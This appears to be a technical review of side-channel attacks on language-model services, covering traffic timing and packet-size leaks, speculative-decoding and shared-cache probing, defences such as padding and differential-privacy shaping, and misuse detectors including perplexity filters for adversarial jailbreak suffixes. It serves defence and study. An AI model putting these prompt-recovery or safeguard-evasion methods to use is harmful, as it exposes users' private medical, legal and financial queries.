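This standard is demanding because a service fails if an attacker can find even one pair of conversations that can be told apart by their traffic. A request for ordered numbers and a request for random numbers may be such a pair. Failing does not mean that an eavesdropper can read any conversation. But passing would be much stronger evidence of privacy than showing that one particular attack does not work, because it would rule out every practical way of using the traffic to tell conversations apart, including classifiers not yet built.

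Soleimani and colleagues showed that real services that stream their answers can leak private details. Their attack works out the sizes of the tokens and whether a decoding shortcut produced them. It predicted private details in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and with 50% to 90% accuracy on ChatGPT. Whether 50% is better than chance depends on the number of possible answers, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 10% of the time with ten.

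### Timing compared with packet size

Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes, because the server may send several drafted tokens in one larger packet when they pass the check together. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used these sizes to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They tested four kinds of speculative decoding, varying the randomness of the model's word choice.

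| Method | Source of the draft | Accuracy with low randomness | Accuracy with high randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A collection of stored text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Guessing | – | 2% | 2% |

More randomness makes repeated answers to the same question less alike, so the pattern is harder to recognise. REST was an exception because its drafts came from a fixed collection and were accepted or rejected in much the same places each time.

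Accuracy was much lower when the attacker did not know the exact questions. For reworded versions of the 50 questions, it was at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the researchers trained the attack only on questions about the symptoms of 50 common diseases, not on the users' real questions. It named a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random choices from the same list. The attack can therefore reveal some information about a user's illness, but the highest accuracy figures apply only to a fixed list of questions that the attacker has already tried.

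Wei and colleagues also compared packet sizes with the delays that Carlini and Nasr had used. They ran EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Packet sizes identified the question, out of 50, 77.6% of the time, and timing did so 14.4% of the time. When the researchers simulated a busy server, the figure for timing fell to 6.4%. The 94.7% that Carlini and Nasr reported for GPT-3.5 is compatible with these results, since choosing between two questions is much easier than choosing among 50. Still, the results suggest that timing alone is a weak signal on a busy system.

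The comparison may overstate the accuracy achieved with packet sizes under heavy load. The researchers report the same accuracy with and without heavy load, reasoning that load does not change the sizes. But in this test they used arrival times to decide which packets belonged together, and long delays could cause errors in that grouping.

### Attackers who can add to the prompt

An attacker who can influence the prompt can learn more than one who only watches. In Carlini and Nasr's example, the attacker is a company that builds a research tool on another firm's model. The user's text stays private on their device, but the company controls the prompt text around it and can see how long each reply takes.

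The company could send the same private text many times with different instructions attached. The timing of each reply differs slightly, and the timings together reveal much more than one would alone. In tests on open systems, Carlini and Nasr used 100 added instructions and correctly identified which of 1,000 known prompts a user had chosen every time.

Carlini and Nasr also recovered parts of a secret number that was not on any list of known prompts. Their attack adds a question that the large model can answer but the small drafting model cannot. Whether the large model accepts the draft then depends on the true answer, and the delay before the next token shows whether it did. In tests on two pairs of models, this method correctly determined whether a guess at the first digit was right in 97.2% and 99.3% of cases. They demonstrated that they could recover secrets this way on open models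 only. They told OpenAI about their attacks in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024.

Speculative decoding can also expose the provider's own data. REST drafts tokens from a collection of stored text, so any drafted token the model accepts must be in that collection. Wei and colleagues, acting as an ordinary user, recovered about 200,000 different sequences from a test collection in three hours. If a provider filled such a collection with customers' conversations, other customers might be able to extract parts of them.

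### What a shared cache reveals about other customers

Services speed up repeated prompts by storing results in a cache, which can work in two ways. In prefix caching, the server saves the intermediate results from processing a prompt and reuses them for any later prompt that begins with the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored prompt, "The quick brown fox jumps". The server can reuse its work on the first four words for a new prompt that begins "The quick brown fox", but it can reuse nothing for one that begins "A quick brown fox", because the first word is different. Semantic caching stores whole answers instead and returns them when a new question means nearly the same as an old one.

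Either kind can tell one customer about another's prompts if the two share a cache.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, tested how much an attacker could learn this way. On their own machines, they set up a medical service modelled on a real one. Patients filled in a form with six fields, including age, gender, disease history and symptoms, and the service put the entries into a fixed prompt in a fixed order. An attacker who knew the form could guess one field at a time, since a correct guess meant more of the prompt was already in the cache. Public medical conversations helped the attacker guess likely combinations, such as diseases common at a certain age.

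The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases, a precise description of the symptoms in 13.5%, and the complete input in 12.5%. For a legal advice service with a semantic cache, it recovered the meaning of the question in 43% to 100% of cases.

The form made the attack much easier because it fixed the order of the information and limited what could come next, whereas an ordinary chat can begin with almost anything. The attacker also had to use the same machine as the victim and finish before the stored results expired. At the time, OpenAI's usually expired after five to ten minutes. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits InputSnatch and two similar attacks with reconstructing prompts 100% of the time, but Zheng and colleagues report nothing close to that for complete prompts.

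### The audit of commercial services

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether real services shared caches between accounts. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts that began with the same letters from another. They compared the response times for the second account's prompts with those for entirely new prompts. Because the letters were random, other customers were unlikely to have sent the same text. They also set a very strict statistical threshold, which made false positives unlikely.

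They found caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's, and both companies said so in their documentation.

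The count of eight is probably too low, because Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times. The company's own usage records showed that it had a cache and kept each user's cache separate.

On most of the affected services, a single request was enough to cache a prompt. The AUPRC scores for telling cached prompts from new ones were mostly around 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These scores came from prompts of 5,000 tokens in which the first 95% matched. As the prompts or the matching parts became shorter, the scores fell towards the level of guessing.

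Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time and failed. One extra cached token changed the response time too little to measure reliably, and a single mistake would ruin every later guess. Repeating a measurement did not help much, because the first attempt had put the attacker's own guess into the cache. They did not rule out better attacks, especially on fixed forms like the one in InputSnatch.

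They told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding model before the paper came out.

### Caches in 2026

Commercial services now generally limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). *Mirage* (2026) describes separate caches as the most direct defence, although the provider can then no longer reuse work across customers.

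The separation can fail when customers reach a model through another company. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. When requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, the sharing reappeared at all three. For Groq, every reply that included a count of cached tokens showed that most of the prompt had come from the cache. For OpenAI, the same was true of 4.8% of requests from a different account. For Fireworks, the sharing was detectable from timing.

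*KeyPooling* (2026) attributes the problem to relays that send many customers' requests under shared credentials. The provider treats those customers as one account, so their requests share a cache. An attacker may not need to time the replies, because some providers report how many tokens came from the cache.

Some researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying fast replies so that they look like slow ones. Sun and Xiao found that this does not completely hide the saved time. The machine still finishes the cached request early and starts the next one sooner, so an attacker with other requests in the queue can notice the difference. In Sun and Xiao's tests on their own machines, running at up to half of capacity, a single attempt could detect whether a known text of at least 256 tokens was cached, with an advantage of 0.98 or more. The attack does not work if the attacker and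 the victim have separate caches.

### Watching traffic and sending requests

The attacks need different kinds of access, and each also depends on what the attacker already knows.

| Signal | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Total response time | Watch encrypted traffic | The task and the possible languages or labels |
| Speculative decoding, by watching | Watch encrypted traffic | The likely questions or topics |
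| Speculative decoding, by adding text | Add to the user's prompts and time the replies | The possible prompts, or the form of the secret |
| Shared cache | Send requests to the same cache as the victim | A close guess at the start of the prompt, or at its meaning |

Even attackers who only watch usually send some requests of their own beforehand to learn how the service behaves, but they do not need to send any while the victim is using it.

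Someone who watches a connection may know whose it is but learns only roughly what the person asked. Probing a cache can confirm an exact piece of text, though the attacker may not know who wrote it. That can still do harm if the text contains a name, or if only a few people could have written it. Providers can also investigate cache probing more easily, because every guess leaves a request in their logs, while recording traffic from the same Wi-Fi network does not.

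## Tests of padding, batching and other ways to hide the signals

Separate caches stop customers from probing one another's prompts, but they don't stop an eavesdropper on the network. To defend against eavesdroppers, a service has to change its traffic. It can make packets longer, send fewer of them, mix in fake ones or send everything on a fixed schedule. Researchers have tested all of these methods, and several large AI companies have adopted random padding, one of those that add the least overhead.

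### Random padding

Random padding varies in length from one message to the next. Cloudflare introduced it in its Workers AI service in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. The service already sent each token in a small data record, and Cloudflare added a field called "p" to hold a random string. In its example, the token "a" has 29 characters of padding and "southern" has two, so the shorter word produces the longer packet.

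Customers did not have to change their software. Cloudflare also padded answers that passed through AI Gateway, its relay for models run by other companies. It had seen no malicious use of the attack. When its engineers tried the researchers' demonstration on other answers and models, the accuracy varied enormously.

McDonald and Bar Or later tested such padding against an attack that recognises a subject. Padding lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9% on answers they recorded from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers. They think the remaining accuracy probably comes from timing, which padding does not change, and from the way sizes add up over an answer.

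Random padding hides the length of a single token better than the length of a whole answer, because the random amounts average out. Suppose that a service adds between 0 and 30 characters to each token, or 15 on average, which is enough to hide the length of a four-letter word. Over an answer of 400 tokens, the padding comes to about 6,000 characters, typically give or take only 180. If the answer itself has 1,800 characters, an observer who knows the average can estimate its length to within about 10%. The observer can also count the tokens. Padding every message to the same size would hide the lengths completely but not the count, and every message would have to be as long as the longest.

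McDonald and Bar Or judge that padded traffic probably poses no practical risk from current techniques, and Microsoft says the same of its own fix. The published scores are weak support for this. In the main experiment, the attack on the same model and servers had an AUPRC of 93.4% without padding, almost the same as the 92.9% with padding. For the unpadded traffic, the researchers projected that an attacker could find 5% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for every target. If the attacker wanted to find 10%, only 2.3% of the alerts would be correct. The two experiments used different recordings, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The same kind of projection for padded traffic would be better evidence than the AUPRC.

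### Batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching by merging the packets in their existing recordings into groups and adding up the sizes and times within each group. Groups of five left the observer with a fifth as many measurements and lowered the AUPRC for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service from 98.2% to 94.8%.

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked unusually poorly on it, for reasons they could not explain. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk.

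Batching has not always worked as well in real services. The attack scored 99% on Alibaba's models, for example, and also did well against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time. One possible reason is that a real service may send whatever is ready, so the size of each batch can depend on the text, whereas every batch in the simulation held the same number of packets. McDonald and Bar Or advise testing batching separately for each model and host.

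They also simulated dummy packets, which are fake messages of realistic size. The service would send them at random moments, and the user's software would discard them. The real text would arrive without delay, but the service would send two to three times as much data. For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service, the AUPRC fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. Separate tests of sizes and timing show that the effect varied widely between models.

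| Model and host | Sizes only: before → after | Timing only: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 95.1% → 84.3% | 77.1% → 72.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |

Dummy packets made almost no difference for Gemini, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time. McDonald and Bar Or tested each defence on its own, so their results do not show how well a combination would work.

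### Fixed schedules and mathematical guarantees

Constant-rate sending gives the strongest protection. The sender transmits packets of equal size at equal intervals, fills them with dummy data when there is nothing to send, and holds data back when there is too much. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) tested this on video in *NetShaper*. Their classifier used encrypted traffic to identify which of 40 videos someone was watching, with 99% accuracy. Constant-rate sending reduced its accuracy to 2.5%, the same as guessing among the 40 videos.

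The drawback is that the sender has to set the rate for the busiest moment, so at other times most of the traffic is dummy data. Sabzi and colleagues built NetShaper to follow demand more closely while limiting how much the changes in traffic reveal. It works in three steps:

1. Outgoing data waits in a queue.
2. At fixed intervals, NetShaper measures the length of the queue and adds a random number, which may be negative.
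3. It sends that many bytes. If there is too little data in the queue, it adds dummy bytes, and if there is too much, the rest waits.

The random number provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from the output. Take two similar streams of data, d and d′, and any set R of traffic patterns that an observer might see. If M is the shaping process, then

P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

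Here ε limits how much more likely the patterns can be with one stream than with the other, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. With ε = 1, the patterns can be at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. NetShaper draws its random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

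where Δ is the largest difference between two streams that the guarantee has to cover. Halving ε therefore doubles the noise.

The guarantee holds against every classifier, including ones nobody has built yet. In the same study, an older classifier identified videos with 85% accuracy when there were 20 possible videos, but only 1% when there were 100. The researchers' new classifier stayed above 99%. Anyone who tested the larger collection with only the older classifier would have thought the traffic was safe.

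Settings with low enough overhead for practical use offer little formal protection. NetShaper defeated both classifiers with ε as high as 1,000, but Sabzi and colleagues say that even 200 is too large for a meaningful guarantee. At 200, the limit e^ε is a number with 87 digits. Reducing ε to 1 would take at least 60 times as much noise. The guarantee also weakens as a stream continues. With ε = 1 for every five seconds of video, the total ε reaches 8.92 after five minutes and 38.8 after an hour.

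NetShaper added about a thousandth as much dummy data as constant-rate sending, but the constant rate in that comparison was high enough for 1,000 simultaneous users. The delay depended mostly on the interval. Small files took 30 milliseconds on average with 10-millisecond intervals and 77 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals. Sabzi and colleagues tested NetShaper on videos and web pages but not on AI chats. It needs equipment or software at both ends of the connection.

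### What AI companies changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their attack in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", containing random text of varying length, and Microsoft copied it. Mistral added a field that has a similar effect and is called "p", like Cloudflare's.

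Other providers declined to make changes, and several did not answer repeated messages. The researchers do not name them. In 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues still listed batching and light padding by AI services among the defences that need more research.

### Conversations recovered despite defences

A provider's padding protects only the connection it controls. Many people reach a model through another company's app, whose server receives the padded answer, extracts the text and sends it on in its own format. *NetEcho* found that common software for building such apps sends the tokens on one at a time, without padding. An eavesdropper near the user then sees the same traffic as if the provider had not padded the answer.

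The researchers sorted AI services into seven types and found full defences in only one, the chat websites of the largest companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These sites combined batching with padding, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. According to the study, Cloudflare was the only company known to pad the answers it sends to developers' programs. OpenAI's fix came two months before the study appeared, so the description of OpenAI's developer interface may already have been out of date.

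The researchers then tried to identify the topic of conversations on the other six types of service, from a list of ten medical or ten legal topics. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Defence | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat website | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's developer interface | Batches of one to three tokens | 93.7% | 88.7% |
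| GPT-4o's developer interface | Batches of about two tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chat app built on GPT-4o | Batching between OpenAI and the app only | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Test interface on the researchers' machines | Batches of varying size | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| Test chat app on the researchers' machines | Padding between the model and the app only | 91.6% | 89.6% |

An app can weaken the protection that batching gives by splitting the batches up again. In the two GPT-4o services, attack accuracy on medical topics was 73.0% when users received OpenAI's batches directly and 92.0% when an app split them.

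In a second experiment, the researchers tried to recover the whole conversation. An attacker who had collected conversations from the same service looked for those with traffic similar to the target's, then used language models to guess the user's prompt and the answer. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the average similarity to the real conversation was at least 50%. On average, 95% of attempts succeeded, with a range of 78.6% to 100% depending on the service and dataset.

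These rates make the attack look more precise than it was. The medical prompts all followed a similar form, so two different patients' prompts could be very alike. The researchers report recovering about 80% of the medical prompts, by which they mean an average score of about 0.8 on three measures of similarity. But the example prompts that the attack first retrieved from its own collection already averaged 0.80, so most of the score came from finding a similar conversation, and the later steps added little. Those steps added more for legal prompts, raising the average from 0.42 to about 0.54.

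The attack recovered answers best when the service sent each token separately. For legal answers from the chat app built on GPT-4o, the guesses shared 43% more of their wording with the real text than the retrieved examples did. On GPT-4o's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs, the improvement was 3%, and the similarity in meaning fell by 6%. Even small batches can therefore make the text much harder to recover, although the topic remains fairly easy to identify.

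The researchers also used the topic test to simulate stronger defences. With padding, the attacker could use only the number of tokens in each group. The attack then did no better than guessing on GPT-4o. On DeepSeek's developer interface, it still identified 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones, because DeepSeek uses a shortcut that produces several tokens at once.

Adding up to 20% dummy packets usually had little effect on accuracy. When there were as many dummy packets as real ones, accuracy fell to 12–15% for DeepSeek's developer interface and 33–39% for the app built on GPT-4o. The individual figures are erratic. In one test, accuracy was 69% with 1% dummy packets and 94% with 5%, which cannot be an effect of the defence. The large falls with many dummy packets are therefore more convincing than the small differences with few.

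### Rewording prompts and changing the temperature

Some countermeasures change the conversation instead of the network. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, added instructions cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, reduced it less, to between 75.0% and 88.8%.

Both changes worked by making the traffic unlike the classifier's training examples. An attacker who trained on several wordings and temperatures would probably lose less accuracy. The benchmark tested these countermeasures only against attacks that identify the model, but most users have more reason to hide what they asked. Temperature made no significant difference to McDonald and Bar Or's attack, which recognises the subject of a prompt.

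### Why hiding one signal leaves others

Most defences change one property of the traffic, and *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) sorts them by which one. Padding changes the sizes of packets but not their timing or direction, while some kinds of dummy packet mainly disguise the pattern of traffic in each direction. A classifier trained on the defended traffic can use the properties that the defence leaves unchanged.

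Pouryousef and colleagues measured how far one signal can replace another by removing one group of measurements at a time and retraining their classifier to identify the model.

| Measurements available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95.7% |
| All except timing | 95.7% |
| All except packet sizes | 95.8% |
| All except bursts | 86.3% |

They conclude that hiding only packet sizes or only timing would not stop the main leak. This is plausible, but they tested it by removing measurements from a classifier, not by changing the traffic. Real padding would also change the burst measurements, because the number of bytes in a burst is the sum of its packet sizes. The experiment shows that the signals overlap, but it did not measure how well padding would work.

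Changing one part of the timing can also create a new signal in another. *Mirage*, which deals with shared caches, gives the example of a service that delays the first token of a cached answer to make it look uncached, while the model keeps generating. If the delay is 300 milliseconds and each token takes 20, about 15 more tokens are ready when the first is sent, and their sudden arrival reveals the delay. Mirage instead delays the whole answer and keeps the gaps between tokens. Cached answers have to wait about as long as the slowest uncached ones, because shorter delays left differences that an attacker could use.

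### Privacy, speed and bandwidth

A rough calculation shows how much overhead each defence would add. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens of four characters each, the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, and each packet has 91 bytes of wrapping, as in Cloudflare's example.

| Defence | Data sent | Extra wait for the first words | What an observer still learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 kB | None | The length and timing of every token |
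| Random padding of 0 to 30 characters | 55 kB | None | Number and timing of tokens, approximate total length |
| Batches of five tokens | 11 kB | 0.08 seconds | Size and timing of each batch |
| Dummy packets | 95 to 143 kB | None | A blurred version of sizes and timing |
| Whole answer at once | 2 kB | 10 seconds | Total size and total time |
| Constant rate for 40 seconds, in 120-byte packets | 240 kB | None | That a conversation took place |

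Sending tokens in batches of five reduces the amount of data because each batch needs only one wrapping. Batching also slows delivery, and large batches make the text appear in jerks. Waiting for the whole answer saves the most data but gives up the main benefit of streaming.

The constant-rate service would have room for 2,000 tokens, so a 500-token answer would use a quarter of its packets. The service would have to keep sending packets after the answer ended, since stopping would reveal the length. Even so, 240 kB is less than three typical pages from the medical website that Sabzi and colleagues used in their tests. Bandwidth is therefore a much weaker objection for text chats than for video, at least for a single user. A provider with millions of users would have to pay for the extra data and keep every connection open longer.

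Compatibility may matter more to many companies. *NetEcho* warns that extra fields in the standard message format can cause problems in other companies' software. Cloudflare's experience suggests these problems are manageable. Many other services copy OpenAI's format, so OpenAI's adoption of padding should make it easier for them to add it too. Apps that repackage answers still need their own defences.

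Users can do less than providers to hide these signals. Microsoft advises users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choose providers with defences, turn off streaming where possible and use a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN can stop others on the same Wi-Fi network from seeing which AI service someone is using, but it does not hide the sizes and timing of the traffic. *Whistledown* (2025) describes a tool that disguises names in prompts, but does not claim that the tool stops traffic analysis. According to the paper, full protection would require padding, processing that always takes the same time, and an anonymity network such as Tor, and together these would make the service much slower.

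## Experiments on detecting misuse from request volume, length and reasoning effort

The provider has exact token counts, times and account records for every request, even with padding and batching. A detector that used only these records would need little compute and would still work for customers whose text the provider has agreed not to keep.

Researchers have hardly tested misuse detectors that use only request volume, prompt length and reasoning effort. Most experiments on these signals also use the content of the prompts or of the model's reasoning.

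| Target of the detector | Data it uses | Can it work without the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying of a model | Text or images from many requests | No |
| Attack text generated by a program | How unusual the wording is, and the prompt's length | No |
| Prompts in code or cipher | Numbers of characters and tokens | Yes, for English |
| A model that cheats at its task | The model's reasoning, cut short at several points | No |
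| A model tricked into reasoning too long | Number of reasoning tokens | Yes |
| Unusual volume, bursts or cost | Numbers and times of requests | Yes, but almost untested |

The experiments that come closest to testing metadata alone, such as Li and colleagues' search for malicious agents, use encrypted traffic. A provider has more precise data than a network observer, so it might find more malicious agents, but nobody knows how many more.

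### How the spacing of requests can reveal copying

Copying a model by training another on its answers, also called model extraction, takes many requests, so high volume is a warning sign. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how copiers can reduce the number of requests they need by using earlier answers to choose more informative questions. A simple request count becomes less useful as copying takes fewer requests.

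An early detector for image classifiers, *PRADA* (2018), instead compared a customer's requests with each other. For each new image, it measured the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model had put in the same class. The researchers expected an ordinary customer's distances to follow roughly a bell curve, as distances between random points do. The copying methods of the time altered real images by controlled amounts, so many of the distances were almost the same and formed spikes instead of a bell curve.

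Once a customer has contributed more than 100 distances, the detector uses a standard statistical test to score how well those distances fit the curve, with 1 for a perfect fit. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alert. On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms. The detector caught two copying methods after 120 and 130 requests, and a slower one after 5,560.

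Copying was harder to detect with road signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of the four copying methods. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four, three of them within 440 requests, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes one group of simulated customers, who sent series of pictures of the same sign as a car approached it, as a road-sign model in a real car would receive. Because the pictures in each series were very similar, the 0.94 threshold gave many false alarms for this group.

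The copier switched from real images to altered ones after 100 requests for digits and 430 for road signs, and most of the alerts came soon after the switch. The detector was therefore recognising a particular way of copying. *D-ADD* (2025) found that the detector barely reacted to copying with natural images, even when these made up 30% of the mix.

The detector also needs the images themselves. The number of requests only determines when it has enough data to begin.

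### Comparing a batch of text prompts with normal traffic

The same general idea works better for text when the detector compares whole batches of requests. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their detector then works in three steps:

1. It repeatedly compares random batches of normal prompts with each other, to learn how much normal traffic varies.
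2. It compares a new batch of 1,500 prompts, called a window, with 20 batches of normal prompts and averages the results.
3. It raises an alert if this average is larger than 95% of the differences it found between normal batches.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its squared form, which the detector uses, it is

difference = average similarity within the normal batch + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two

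If prompts in the new window resemble normal prompts as much as normal prompts resemble each other, the terms cancel and the difference is about zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the normal batch, 0.50 within the new window, and 0.25 between them. The difference is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. Each prompt in the window may look innocent, but together they cover a different range of subjects or styles from normal prompts.

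Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of copying and normal traffic. The copying prompts came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and passages from Wikipedia. The normal prompts came from chat logs and from collections of film reviews, news articles and other texts. The researchers also mixed the two, because a provider may monitor many customers' traffic together and a copier may also send ordinary requests.

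The table compares these results with those of two older methods, which the researchers adapted to the same test. One measures how far prompts lie from the centre of normal traffic, adjusting for how widely that traffic usually spreads. The other is the spacing test from 2018.

| Copying prompts in the window | MMD: windows flagged | Distance from the centre: windows flagged | Spacing test: windows flagged |
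|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| All | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

The method based on distance from the centre caught more of the windows with 5% copying, but it also flagged about one normal window in seven. Before the researchers adapted it, the spacing test did even worse on text. It flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of copiers, so it could not distinguish the two groups.

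### Why small amounts of copying are hard to find

The signal shrinks much faster than the share of copying. If a fraction ρ of the prompts in a window come from a copier, the expected difference from normal traffic is

difference for the mixed window = ρ² × difference for pure copying

With 10% copying, the difference is 1/100 of the difference for pure copying. With 5%, it is 1/400, and random variation between normal batches can easily hide it.

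Larger windows make copying easier to detect because random variation averages out. In tests on five of the 14 pairs, 5% copying was detected in only 1.2% of windows of 100 prompts, compared with 74.4% of windows of 1,500. But larger windows delay detection, since a customer who sends 50 prompts a day would take a month to fill a window of 1,500. A provider could fill it sooner by combining customers' prompts, but an alert would then apply to the whole group and someone would have to work out which account was responsible.

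Liu and colleagues also tried a looser threshold, lowering the difference needed to flag a new window from the 95th percentile of normal comparisons to the 90th. On these five pairs, this raised detection of 5% copying from 74.4% to 83.6% and false alarms from none to 1.6%.

### What counted as normal

The false alarm rate was much lower than 5%, even though 5% of normal comparisons exceed the threshold. This is probably because each new window's score is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than any one of them.

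The test used 50 normal windows for each pair in each of three runs, or 2,100 in total, so a rate of 0.3% means about six false alarms. Each pair's windows all came from the same fifth of the normal prompts, so the 2,100 windows were less varied than the same number from different weeks or customers would be.

The bigger uncertainty is that the normal traffic in many of the pairs came from a single task. A batch of Wikipedia passages stands out in the traffic of a model that judges film reviews, but it might not in that of a general chatbot, which receives film reviews, Wikipedia passages and medical questions every day. A lawful customer who starts a large new project, such as sorting 100,000 medical records, would also send prompts unlike the usual mix. The experiment did not test how often such customers would cause false alarms.

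The provider also needs a clean sample of normal traffic. When Liu and colleagues made copying prompts 1% of the reference sample, detection of windows with 5% copying fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows, because it had learned to treat a mixture of normal use and copying as normal. A provider that has already missed a copier could therefore have a much worse detector.

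This detector reads only the prompts, not the time of each request, the account behind it or the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest adding timestamps and account data but did not measure how much these would improve the results or how well they would work alone.

### Alarms for volume, bursts and cost

Proposals to monitor usage are much more common than tests of such monitoring. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose records that companies should keep for 14 kinds of threat. Many of these records, such as the number of requests, sudden bursts, tokens per request and cost per user, require no content. They also suggest looking for accounts that repeatedly come close to their usage limit without exceeding it, and for single prompts that set off unusually many tool calls.

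Detecting other signals on their list requires the text or a fingerprint of it. For example, a series of prompts that differ by only one or two tokens may mean someone is exploring how the model responds to small changes.

The paper gives examples of what an alarm might look for, such as more than 100,000 tokens for one request, or a fall from 40% to 2% in the share of requests that a cache can answer. It does not measure how often such events occur in normal use or how many attacks they would reveal.

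High volume has many lawful explanations. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone copying a specialised model by sending it about 50,000 legal questions. A law firm using the same model to sort its archive could send as many requests, perhaps overnight and all in the same format. Both accounts would show heavy, regular use with prompts of similar length. A volume alarm could help a provider choose which accounts to examine, but could not by itself distinguish the firm from the copier.

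A good test would use real accounts that investigators had already classified, including many of the heaviest lawful users. Providers have such data, and some have reported real copying campaigns, but outside researchers rarely have access to it. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to use volume to decide which accounts to review first, while recognizing that its error rate is unknown.

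### Prompt length and unusual wording

The use of length alongside another measure is better documented. Some attacks add a seemingly meaningless string of text, found by a program, that makes models more likely to comply with a forbidden request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to detect these strings by measuring how poorly a language model predicts them.

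Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary English usually has a low perplexity. Almost 90% of the attack prompts that the researchers generated had a perplexity above 1,000.

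However, some harmless prompts score even higher. Single words and short phrases often have a high perplexity because the model has little context for predicting them. Code, mathematics, misspellings and foreign words often do too. A filter that used perplexity alone would block many harmless requests.

Alon and Kamfonas trained a LightGBM classifier on the perplexity and length of prompts. They used 1,407 attack prompts generated by a program, 79 written by people, and almost 175,000 normal prompts. Length helped distinguish the attacks because they combined a full request with a long string of strange text, while many of the normal prompts with very high perplexity were short.

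They scored the classifier with F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × correct alerts ÷ (5 × correct alerts + 4 × missed attacks + false alarms)

The classifier scored 94.2% using perplexity and length, compared with 87.2% for the better of two thresholds based on perplexity alone. In the test, it caught 355 attacks and missed 27. Given the formula for the score, these numbers imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 normal prompts. The scores for perplexity alone imply a few dozen false alarms.

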